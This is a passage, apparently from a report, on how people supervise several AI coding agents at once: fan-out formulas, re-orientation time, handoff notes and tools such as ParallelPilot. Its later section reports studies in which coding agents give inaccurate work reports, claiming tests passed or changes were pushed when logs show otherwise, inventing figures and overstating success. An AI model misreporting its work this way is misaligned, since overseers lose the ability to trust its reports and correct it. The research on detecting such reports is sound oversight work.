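A robot or agent also waits before its supervisor gets to it. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish between the time a drone waits while the operator deals with it, the time it waits in a queue behind other drones, and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The first of these is already part of interaction time. They add the other two together as waiting time (WT) and revise the formula:

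FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, agents that worked for 12 minutes and needed 4 minutes of attention allowed a fan-out of 4. An average wait of 2 minutes would reduce it to 12/(4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, using one of the four levels of automated help described earlier, with three people per level. After at least an hour and a half of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced them to change their plans and one with 13.

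| Kind of waiting | When the clock ran | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| Queue | While the person finished with another drone, if they then went straight to the waiting one | 35.0 seconds |
| Not noticed | While a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing | 263.7 seconds |

In Cummings and Mitchell's study, drones waited far longer for people to notice a problem than for them to solve it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the revised formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automation. The 36% fall was at the most automated level, and they attribute it to lost situation awareness.

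The exact percentages are not very reliable, because there were only three people at each level. They also depend on how many drones each person supervised, since people supervising two drones would have had shorter queues. The formula also counts a drone's time in the queue as interaction time, although the operator spends that time helping another drone. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about delays than for working out how many agents to start.

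### Noticing and understanding

A supervisor who doesn't know that an agent has stopped needs a signal, while one who has opened the session and can't follow it needs an explanation. The drone experiment doesn't separate these two problems cleanly. If a person had spotted a problem and was silently studying the map, the software would have recorded them as not having noticed it. The opposite would have happened in the billing example, where the programmer didn't see the bug-fix agent's question for six minutes but was busy with a review, so those minutes would have counted as time in a queue.

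Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure re-orientation separately but couldn't. Their software tracked the cursor, which showed when a person started working on a drone but not when they understood its situation. The 81.5 seconds therefore include re-orientation, along with solving the problem and sending the solution. Cummings and Mitchell expected people who kept better track of the drones to re-orient faster, so losing track of drones and re-orienting slowly may often occur together.

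An alarm can fix the first problem. In an experiment in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing as many sums as they could. They either steered it continuously or set a series of points for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alarm, people who had set points took significantly longer to deal with a stuck robot than people who were steering. With a beep and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared.

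The whole maze was always on the screen, so people had little to work out once they noticed that the robot had stopped. An alarm at 10:15 would have alerted the programmer to the rounding question, but they would still have had to recall the request and read three changed files. It would also have interrupted their review of the export code, and they would have had to re-orient to that afterwards.

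### The effect on fan-out

This example uses invented times to show how much re-orientation could matter. Suppose each agent works acceptably for 20 minutes, and the supervisor then needs 4 minutes to decide what it should do and tell it. Suppose also that the supervisor notices immediately when an agent needs help, and that no agent has to queue.

| Re-orientation time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
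|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 4.3 |
| 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |

A fan-out of 4.3 means that the supervisor can manage four agents with a little time to spare. Each agent's cycle lasts 26 minutes (20 alone and 6 with the supervisor), so four agents take up 24 of the supervisor's 26 minutes.

Six minutes of re-orientation halves the number of agents a supervisor can handle and takes up 60% of the working day, which the supervisor spends finding out what agents have done. Cutting those six minutes to two would raise fan-out from 3 to 4.3. With re-orientation still at six minutes, agents would have to run for 33 minutes at a time instead of 20 to produce the same increase.

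The table assumes that re-orientation takes the same time however long the agent has been working. It probably takes longer after a long run, because the supervisor has forgotten more and the agent has done more. A simple way to represent this is:

R = a + b × NT

R is the re-orientation time, a is a fixed cost of returning at all, and b is the extra re-orientation for each minute the agent worked alone. If D is the time for deciding and instructing, fan-out becomes:

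FO = 1 + NT / (a + D + b × NT)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by NT gives:

FO = 1 + 1 / (b + (a + D)/NT)

As agents run for longer, (a + D)/NT shrinks towards zero and fan-out approaches 1 + 1/b. It can't go any higher, however long the agents can work alone. If a is 1 minute, b is 0.1 and D is still 4 minutes, the results are:

| Time each agent works alone | Re-orientation time | Fan-out |
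|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.9 |
| 60 minutes | 7 minutes | 6.5 |
| 8 hours | 49 minutes | 10.1 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 11 |

Tripling the run from 20 minutes to an hour less than doubles fan-out. If re-orientation had stayed at 3 minutes, an hour-long run would have allowed 9.6 agents instead of 6.5.

The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), compares the supervisor's position to Amdahl's law. Under that law, the parts of a program that must run one step at a time limit how much extra processors can speed up the whole. The ceiling on the number of agents is an instance of the law. If every ten minutes of agent work requires one minute from the supervisor, the supervisor does one-eleventh of the total, and adding agents can make the work at most 11 times as fast as it would be with one.

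For long runs, the value of b matters most, and nobody has measured it. Forgetting alone would probably make it small, since the resumption lag in the video-recorder experiments grew only with the logarithm of the time away. Reading time is more likely to grow in proportion to the length of the run. At the usual reading speed of 238 words a minute, a b of 0.1 gives the supervisor time to read about 24 words for every minute the agent worked. If the supervisor had to read 238 words for every minute, b would be 1 and one person could supervise at most two agents.

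If larger changes also take longer to judge, the ceiling on the number of agents is even lower. An extra 0.1 minutes of deciding for each minute of the run would reduce it from 11 agents to 6. But there would be no ceiling if the supervisor could get everything they needed from a note whose length didn't depend on how long the agent ran.

### Agents that differ or depend on each other

The basic formula assumes that all the agents are similar. When they aren't, averaging their times can hide conflicts between their needs. Say the export agent works for 30 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review, while the bug-fix agent needs a 2-minute answer every 8 minutes. Averaging the two gives a neglect time of 19 minutes, an interaction time of 6 minutes and a fan-out of about 4. Yet the supervisor can't keep even these two going without a delay, because the bug-fix agent will run out of work during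 the export review. A better test for mixed teams, suggested by Crandall and colleagues, is whether each robot can work alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others.

Their formula also requires the robots to be independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. They tested its predictions by measuring how 13 people handled individual robots, then asking 24 others to manage teams of three. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed a lot of guidance, people did better than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so participants spread the robots out and waited for a target to appear near one of them.

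The billing agents depend on each other, which could make them easier or harder to supervise. Once the programmer understands the rounding function, checking its tests should be quicker. But if the programmer chooses to round only the total, half of those tests may be wrong, and the test-writing agent will then need attention sooner.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor is busy all the time and that agents take turns needing help. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same limit applied to programmers, a fan-out of 4.3 would allow only three agents. Agents also finish at irregular times, so several may stop together even when the supervisor has enough time for them on average.

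Neglect time and interaction time both depend on what counts as acceptable work, and the formula assumes that this standard stays fixed. Someone who approves changes after a glance can run many more agents than someone who reads them. Osmani warns that people who run too many agents tend to review less thoroughly or accept code without forming an opinion of it. A programmer who reports running ten agents may therefore have lowered the standard rather than found a way around the limit.

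### Making several decisions in one visit

Supervisors can spend less time re-orienting by letting a session's decisions accumulate and making them in one visit. Three decisions take 3(R + D) in separate visits but R + 3D in a single visit. If re-orientation (R) takes 6 minutes and each decision (D) takes 4, handling them together takes 18 minutes instead of 30.

Visiting less often saves less time if re-orientation takes longer after a longer absence. With the figures used for the ceiling, three visits at 20-minute intervals need 3 minutes of re-orientation each, or 9 minutes in total, while a single visit after an hour needs 7 minutes. The supervisor saves only the fixed time for two returns, because catching up on an hour of agent work takes as long in one visit as in three. They might save more in practice, since an agent often rewrites its own earlier code and the supervisor would not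 have to read the replaced version.

Answering an agent's questions in batches makes the agent wait. If it asks questions at 10:15, 10:25 and 10:35 and the supervisor answers them all at 10:35, it waits 20 minutes for the first answer and 10 for the second. Many agents stop at the first question, so they wouldn't reach the later ones before getting an answer. Batching works only if the agent can set a question aside and do other work, and that work may turn out to depend on the answer.

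Osmani recommends a different kind of batching, in which the supervisor reviews four agents in one sitting. He thinks this is much more efficient than checking one agent, doing something else and coming back with the context no longer fresh in mind. He says each return takes minutes, but this is from his own experience and he gives no timings. The supervisor still has to re-orient four times, because each session has its own request and changes, but has to return to their own work less often. A programmer who writes code between reviews would have to pick it up again once instead of four times.

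### Limiting how often agents ask

Another way to make fewer visits is to have agents ask fewer questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to one, two or three questions per task and compared them with agents that had no limit. They tested eight language models on customer service and online shopping. Other models played the customers and revealed what the customer wanted only when the agent asked.

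A language model scored each question by how much of the customer's attention it took. Every question scored at least one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking, for instance because the customer had already answered it. Two people then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time.

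| Question budget | Reduction in attention cost | Share of task score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The task scores held up well partly because agents could do much of the work without asking anything. The last column better shows the effect of the question budgets because it includes only the improvement that came from asking. Agents limited to a single question lost half of that improvement.

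Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues had more success when agents checked each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers before sending it. Under the same budgets, this check reduced the cost by a further 13% with little loss in score. It removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful ones. Agents that reviewed their questions without the record dropped good and bad questions alike.

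These customers never left the conversation, so the attention they spent on questions did not include re-orientation. A supervisor returning from another session needs more time and attention for each question, so avoiding bad questions should matter more. But coding agents may already ask too little, since users in the SWE-chat records corrected Claude Code far more often than it asked them anything. A strict limit on questions would do little for those users. Even in the shopping tasks, agents with no limit on questions uncovered only 31% of the requirements that customers had held back.

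Whether an agent should ask a question or guess depends on how long a wrong guess would take to fix. Suppose the supervisor needs 2 minutes to re-orient and 4 to answer, and would need 20 minutes to find and correct a wrong guess. Ignoring the time the agent spends waiting, asking saves the supervisor time only if the agent has more than a 30% chance of guessing wrong. If the supervisor is still looking at the session, they don't need to re-orient, and the threshold falls to 20%.

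Agents should therefore ask what they can at the start, before the supervisor moves on to another session.

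## Logs, summaries and handoff notes that shorten the return

A supervisor still has to come back to an agent, however many questions it asks at the start, and how quickly they re-orient depends partly on the notes or records they find. Researchers have tested notes that people write for themselves, records that software keeps automatically, and notes that one doctor or agent leaves for another. Most studies looked at whether people or agents finished the work correctly, and hardly any measured how long people took to re-orient.

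### Notes and plans people write for themselves

Programmers write themselves plenty of notes, but an automatic record of their work seems to help more. For *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and DeLine surveyed 371 programmers about how they suspend and resume tasks, then ran a laboratory experiment comparing note-taking alone with two displays of the developer's work before the interruption. One display summarised which parts of the program the developer had worked on, such as named functions. The other showed snippets of code in the order the developer had worked on them. Developers with either display completed their tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes. They strongly preferred the snippets, even though the two displays worked about equally well.

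This may be because people writing a note have to guess what they will forget. At ten o'clock the condition about old invoices may have seemed too obvious to write down. Software records events whether or not they seem important at the time.

The displays showed developers their own work, though, and a few familiar lines of code could remind them of the rest. By contrast, the billing programmer has never seen the code that the bug-fix agent wrote after 10:05, so a snippet of it in the agent's log can inform them but can't remind them of the rest.

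Writing a short plan before leaving a task may also help with the next one. Sophie Leroy, a business school researcher, uses "attention residue" to mean thoughts about an unfinished task that persist during the following one. For *Tasks Interrupted* (2018), she and Theresa Glomb surveyed 202 professionals and ran three laboratory experiments. They describe the method in *A Plan for Managing (Constant) Interruptions at Work* (Harvard Business Review, 2020). The researchers stopped people without warning after five minutes on one task and gave them another. Those who expected to be short of time when they returned to the first task kept thinking about it, and they did worse on the second than people who expected to have plenty of time.

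In two of the experiments, with 66 and 44 students, some students wrote a "ready-to-resume" plan before switching tasks, according to the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018). The plan took less than a minute to write and noted where they had stopped and what they still had to do. The students then reviewed résumés as if they were hiring someone. Those who had written a plan remembered more of what they read, and Harvard Business Review reports that they were 79% more likely to choose the best candidate. With so few students, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

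Leroy and Glomb didn't test whether the plan helped people resume the first task. Leroy expected that it would, but so far the evidence concerns the task people switch to. A programmer who leaves the export review to answer the rounding question might write "date is still plain text here, check that a later function converts it". The experiments suggest that this note would help them think about rounding.

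A plan that takes nearly a minute to write is too long for many switches between agents. Someone who changes sessions twenty times in a morning could spend almost twenty minutes writing plans, and the typical wait in the side-chat study was only 76 seconds. One line is probably enough, and it should record a doubt or an intention, because the agent's next edit may make a note of the supervisor's place in the code out of date.

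### Handoffs between doctors

Hospitals have tested structured handoffs on a much larger scale. At the end of a shift, doctors hand their patients over to colleagues, who have to continue treatment that someone else began. I-PASS is a format for these handoffs, named after the initials of its five parts. Each has a rough equivalent for an agent:

| Part of I-PASS | What it covers in a hospital | Equivalent for the bug-fix session |
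|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How closely the patient needs watching | The agent has stopped and needs an answer |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is there, what has happened and the plan | The request and what the agent has changed |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do, and when | Choose a kind of rounding, then have the agent run the tests |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | If any old invoice changes, stop and ask |
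| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The programmer tells the agent what they have understood |

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared error rates before and after the children's departments of nine hospitals adopted the format. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed (3.0 and 2.8), which makes it less likely that errors fell just because patients were healthier in the second period.

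The study had no comparison group, and the hospitals also trained their doctors, observed handoffs and ran a campaign to keep the programme going. The five-part format may therefore explain only part of the improvement. Spoken handoffs also got no faster, taking 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after. For supervisors, this supports using a fixed structure to avoid mistakes, but it gives no reason to expect a faster return.

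The last part of the format may be the most useful to borrow, because a written summary alone doesn't show whether the reader has understood it. If the programmer replies, "Round only the total. The export won't be affected," the agent can check the reply against the code and point out that the export now uses the same function.

Agent handoffs differ from medical handoffs in other ways. A supervisor has to check an agent's account of its own work, whereas a doctor has examined the patient and takes professional responsibility for what they tell a colleague. A note about an agent can also be shorter, because the supervisor wrote the original request, while the next doctor may know nothing about the patient. The agent's run log also remains available after the first doctor would have left, so the note can omit details as long as it shows where to find them.

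### Three levels of detail in one tool

Some people who run several agents already keep such notes. Seven of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed kept text files of each session's decisions and results. One had a file for every task, with its plan, attempts, progress and remaining work. This person found long logs overwhelming and asked agents for short summaries instead.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to do this automatically. It runs alongside the programmer's usual tools and keeps three layers of record for each session:

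| Layer | What it contains | When a supervisor would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Every event, message and reply, with times | To check a detail |
| Session memory | A mid-length account of context, decisions, progress and important events | To catch up after an absence |
| Tracking summary | One line on current progress, plus key events | To see at a glance how the session is going |

A small language model writes the two shorter layers whenever new messages appear in the session, so the supervisor doesn't have to interrupt the agent to ask for a recap.

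Each task has a card showing the tracking summary, the task's status and the files the agent has touched. A larger model reads the logs for signs of trouble. If an agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for a long time, its card blinks yellow and shows a one-line explanation. If an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green, but the task counts as done only after the supervisor checks the result. In the billing example, the rounding question would have made the card start blinking at 10:15. The programmer could have opened the session memory to see what the agent had done, then answered in the session.

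The tool also has a planning screen, which warns the supervisor if two tasks will edit the same file or if one needs the result of another. Before the three billing sessions started, it might have warned the programmer that they would overlap.

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 people at one company. Each person worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, and had 20 minutes to get agents to complete six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make). They used ParallelPilot for one app and GitHub Copilot for the other. With Copilot, they could open several sessions and take notes however they liked. Half the group used ParallelPilot first.

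| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
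| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People completed tickets 63% faster with the tool, and 14 of the 16 finished all six, compared with eight without it. The real difference may be larger, since anyone who finished early had no tickets left to complete.

However, participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. When asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their usual tools. The rating closest to re-orientation, knowing what each agent was doing, also improved but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The rating for noticing that an agent had stopped improved much more, but an alert can produce that gain without any explanation.

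The experiment tested all of ParallelPilot's features together, so it can't show how much the summaries contributed. Several details suggest that much of the benefit came from the planning screen. People rated it 6.63 out of 7 for usefulness and the dashboard of cards 6.88, but the session logs only 5.09. Those who felt they had gained most in planning and coordination also tended to show the largest gains in tickets completed, while those who felt they had gained most in monitoring tended to report feeling more efficient. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for instance by asking the agent which tasks shared files. Everyone also watched a five-minute video about supervising agents before using the tool, but got no such video with the ordinary setup.

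The tasks also left out the hardest part of a return, because participants didn't have to review the code and couldn't be away from a session for long in a 20-minute block. A programmer who had to approve changes to three files after 40 minutes on other work would depend much more on the session memory than these participants did.

### Notes for agents

Agents also lose track of a task when they have to switch between several. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 200 tasks from real software projects and split the instructions for each into stages. An agent did each task once without interruption. In a second run, it worked on four other unfinished tasks between the stages, all in one long conversation. Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on one could not damage another.

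Across seven combinations of language model and agent software, switching reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's share, for example, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. The code was exactly as the agents had left it, so they had lost their grasp of the task. One agent completed a later addition to a task but left an earlier requirement unfinished. Another planned at the end to collect its changes from all the tasks when it should have submitted only one.

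The agents' average loss was 8.1 points when the other tasks involved files in the same folders, and 14.9 when they involved different folders. The memory-for-goals model would predict the opposite for people, with similar tasks causing the most confusion. Chang and colleagues suggest that work on nearby code may have given the agents information they could reuse, but the two groups contained different tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the gap.

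They then built a module to help agents resume, and tested it with two of the models. One part picks out the messages that belong to the current task and hides most of the others. Another keeps a running note of the task's goal, constraints, progress, remaining work, relevant files and uncertainties.

| Share of tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no module | 46.5% | 49.0% |
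| Switching between tasks, no module | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| Switching, with message selection | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Switching, with message selection and notes | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The full module recovered nearly all of the loss for both models, but message selection accounted for most of the gain. The notes added 4.5 points for one model (nine of 200 tasks) and 2.0 for the other (four tasks), and a difference of four tasks could easily be luck. Each of the three billing agents has its own session, so only the programmer has to keep the three tasks apart.

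Notes helped more clearly when one agent took over from another. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had an agent start 75 programming tasks and stopped it at set points, such as after its first edit or first test result. This produced 181 partly finished tasks. A new agent then continued each one from the same code, with different amounts of information about what the previous agent had done. Three fairly small models took the role of the new agent:

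| What the new agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 175 steps, 34.3% solved |
| Code and full log | 41 steps, 52.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% solved |
| Code and free-form summary | 53 steps, 51.4% solved | 33 steps, 44.2% solved | 123 steps, 43.6% solved |
| Code and structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% solved | 39 steps, 43.6% solved | 125 steps, 44.8% solved |

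A step is an action by the agent or a result it got back. Both kinds of note cut the median number of steps by 20% to 46%, mainly because the new agent had less to rediscover. Only Devstral solved a significantly larger share of tasks with the notes. Notes with a fixed structure did about as well as free-form summaries.

Notes were especially useful when the first agent had failed a test and started to fix the problem. Of the 31 tasks where this happened, Devstral solved six with the code alone, 12 with a summary and 11 with a structured note. The code doesn't show which tests failed or why the agent changed a file in response. In one task, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the new agent failed, while agents with the summary or the full log succeeded.

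KC and Budathoki didn't count the work of writing the notes, so the agents' net saving is smaller than it appears in the table. A supervisor might not mind, since the writing takes none of their time.

### One note for two readers

A supervisor and a new agent need to know many of the same things, such as the goal, what the last agent did, which tests failed and what remains. The same note can therefore help the programmer at 10:21 and, if the session has to end, the agent that continues the work. Several of the people Long and colleagues interviewed already read their files themselves and then gave them to the next session.

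The agent and the supervisor differ most in how much they can read. In the takeover experiment, the full log saved agents the most steps, but it added about 80,000 characters to their initial reading, compared with about 2,800 for a structured note. At six characters a word and an ordinary reading speed, a person would need two minutes to read the note and nearly an hour to read the log. An agent taking over should probably get both, and the supervisor just the note, with links to the relevant parts of the log.

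A note for the bug-fix session might look like this:

| Field | Note at 10:15 | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Waiting since 10:15 for an answer. | Choosing which session to open |
| Question | Round each line, or only the total? If only the total, the lines may not add up to it. | Giving the next instruction |
| Request | "Some discounted invoices are a cent wrong. Find the cause and fix it. Invoices already sent to customers must stay as they are." | Recalling the task |
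| Your note at 10:05 | "Only the invoice page uses this function." | Recalling the task |
| Changed since 10:05 | Moved the rounding function into a shared file, which the export also uses. Edited three files. | Finding out what changed |
| Decided without asking | Use one rounding function for invoices and exports. | Finding out what changed, judging it |
| Tried and dropped | Rounding each line. It changed 3 of 40 old invoices by a cent. | Judging the changes |
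| Tests | Invoice tests: 41 passed, 1 failed (total on a discounted invoice). Export tests: not run. | Judging the changes |
| Unsure about | Whether exported totals should change too. | Judging the changes |
| Next step | Apply the answer, then run the invoice and export tests. | Giving the next instruction |

The request is in the programmer's own words because a paraphrase could lose the condition about old invoices. As a similar precaution, KC and Budathoki told each new agent to take its instructions from the original request and to treat the note only as a record to verify.

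The programmer's own line from 10:05 appears directly above the changes made since then, so it is much harder to miss that the export is now affected. The software must record when the programmer last looked at the session to produce this part of the note, but it can do that without the agent's help.

Software can also copy the list of edited files and the test results straight from the log, as it did for the structured notes in the takeover experiment. These fields need less checking than the ones a model writes. The module in Chang and colleagues' experiment similarly records user requirements, tool results and the agent's claims separately, and it cites the original messages for constraints and progress. In the billing note, the line about 40 old invoices should link to the trial that produced it.

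The note also includes things the programmer couldn't get from the finished code, such as the abandoned attempt and the tests the agent didn't run. A new agent would need a few more details, especially the exact command for running the tests. KC and Budathoki found that short notes sometimes left out that command.

### When a note saves time

Reading a note takes time, and so does checking it. An agent-written note shortens the return only if:

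minutes saved > minutes spent reading the note + minutes spent checking it

The minutes saved are those the supervisor would otherwise have spent searching the log and the code. If the supervisor writes part of the note, that writing time also goes on the right-hand side.

In the earlier fan-out example, the programmer needs 6 minutes to re-orient without a note. The sample note has about 145 words, which take a little over half a minute to read. If the programmer spends a full minute reading it carefully, another checking it, and only 2 more searching, re-orientation takes 4 minutes instead of 6. If agents work alone for 20 minutes and each decision takes 4 minutes, this raises fan-out from 3 to 3.5.

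The time saved depends heavily on how much the programmer checks. If they spend 4 minutes rereading all three changed files to confirm the note, the return takes 7 minutes, which is longer than it would have taken without the note. But skipping the check isn't safe either, because agents' reports can be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to check only the claims that could change the decision. For the rounding question, the programmer could open one of the three old invoices that reportedly changed and confirm that the export uses the shared file. They wouldn't need to check the number of passing tests.

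Nobody has measured how long supervisors take to resume work using handoff notes. In the closest experiment, by Yan and colleagues, people answered questions faster with a diagram than with an ordinary log. But a diagram is a different kind of aid from a handoff note, and the participants had never supervised the sessions.

Notes should save more time after long runs, because the log keeps growing while a note with a length limit takes no longer to read. The note has to leave out more of a long run, however, so the supervisor may need to follow more of its links or accept knowing less about the work.

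After a short run, reading a full note can easily take more time than it saves. If the bug-fix agent only needs permission to run the tests, the programmer could probably decide in ten seconds, while reading the whole note would take more than half a minute. If the status and question are at the top, the programmer can approve the request without reading the rest.

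## What a supervisor misses by relying on a summary

Suppose the bug-fix agent reports, "Rounding fixed. All 42 invoice tests pass." If it never ran the tests, the report is false, and checking the run log would reveal that. But the report could be true and still lead the programmer to approve a change that alters the totals in every exported spreadsheet, because nobody ran the export tests. Checking the report for accuracy wouldn't catch that mistake.

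### How often reports are wrong

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares a coding agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final message to the user, using real sessions from the SWE-chat collection. In the 5,115 sessions where the message could be compared with the log, the message referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model also tried to estimate, from the message alone, how many actions of each type the log contained. Its average score was 0.20 and its median 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match.

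These figures mostly reflect how short the messages are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even an accurate message of that length would refer to only 7% of the actions. If the model listed one action per claim, its reconstruction would score about 0.13. Supervisors rarely need to know about every file an agent opened, so low scores don't mean a message is bad.

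The false claims are more worrying. A manual check of 99 claims against the logs found that one agent had reported passing all its tests when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Some agents gave numbers that nothing in the log supported, such as "added 62 new tests".

The study doesn't give a reliable rate of unsupported claims. A language model labelled 35.3% of claims unsupported, but its labels matched the hand coding only 56% of the time, and its errors usually favoured the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

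Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from the same collection with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Some of these errors may not matter to a supervisor, so fewer than 37% of reports would lead to a wrong decision.

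Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated the agent's success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's version hadn't changed. The true share of overstated successes may be lower, because users are more likely to notice a missing change than a wrong number.

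Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to review than code. In this case the 225 test results were real, but they couldn't show where the code had gone.

Software can catch many false claims before a supervisor reads them. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim with the record. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Asking a language model to look for such claims caught 60%. With the better checker, about one bad claim in eight would still reach the supervisor.

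### What true reports leave out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader could learn from an agent's reports. They wrote 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, including some on failed attempts and remaining risks, and had language models answer them. The models scored 52% using the agent's reports, 74% using everything shown in the terminal and 93% using the full record.

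The full record had an advantage because the researchers drew the questions from it and dropped those it couldn't answer. Many of the questions also wouldn't matter to a supervisor. But among the questions that two language models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points. The researchers didn't test human readers, who would also need much longer to read the fuller records. At an ordinary reading speed, the reports would take nearly five minutes and the terminal output about 18.

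Two people examined a sample of 195 missing facts and estimated that the reports did mention more than half of them, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact made no detectable difference to scores, while adding the evidence behind it raised them 19 points above the mention alone. In the billing example, "moved the rounding function" is only a mention. The programmer also needs to know that the export uses the file the function moved to.

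The agents themselves scored 94% when the researchers asked them the same questions, so a supervisor can usually get a missing detail by asking for it. But a programmer who doesn't know that the function has moved has no reason to ask about the export.

A supervisor's memory of the plan can also make a report seem more reliable than it is. On average, agents dropped 28% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. They compared only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, so this doesn't show that the messages were wrong about results. The resemblance could still mislead the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who reviewed the plan in place of the work, because a message that matched the plan would give them little reason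 to look further. The agent wrote both, so the match isn't independent confirmation. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn more generally that the system that did the work may also write the explanation used to justify it.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch the mistakes of an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

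In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at once. The agent's display listed every step, with summaries and screenshots. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Participants also found the display long and repetitive. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back."

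The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. When the agent's answer was wrong, people caught the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. They also took longest with the list, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

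People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. It showed a sensible series of steps but made it hard to see that the agent had done one of them badly.

For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full display and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and the redesigned one for the other four.

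| Measure | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

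The second row is a calculation from the published percentages and averages. It shows that people caught no more errors with the redesigned display. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two right answers that had been rejected with the ordinary display.

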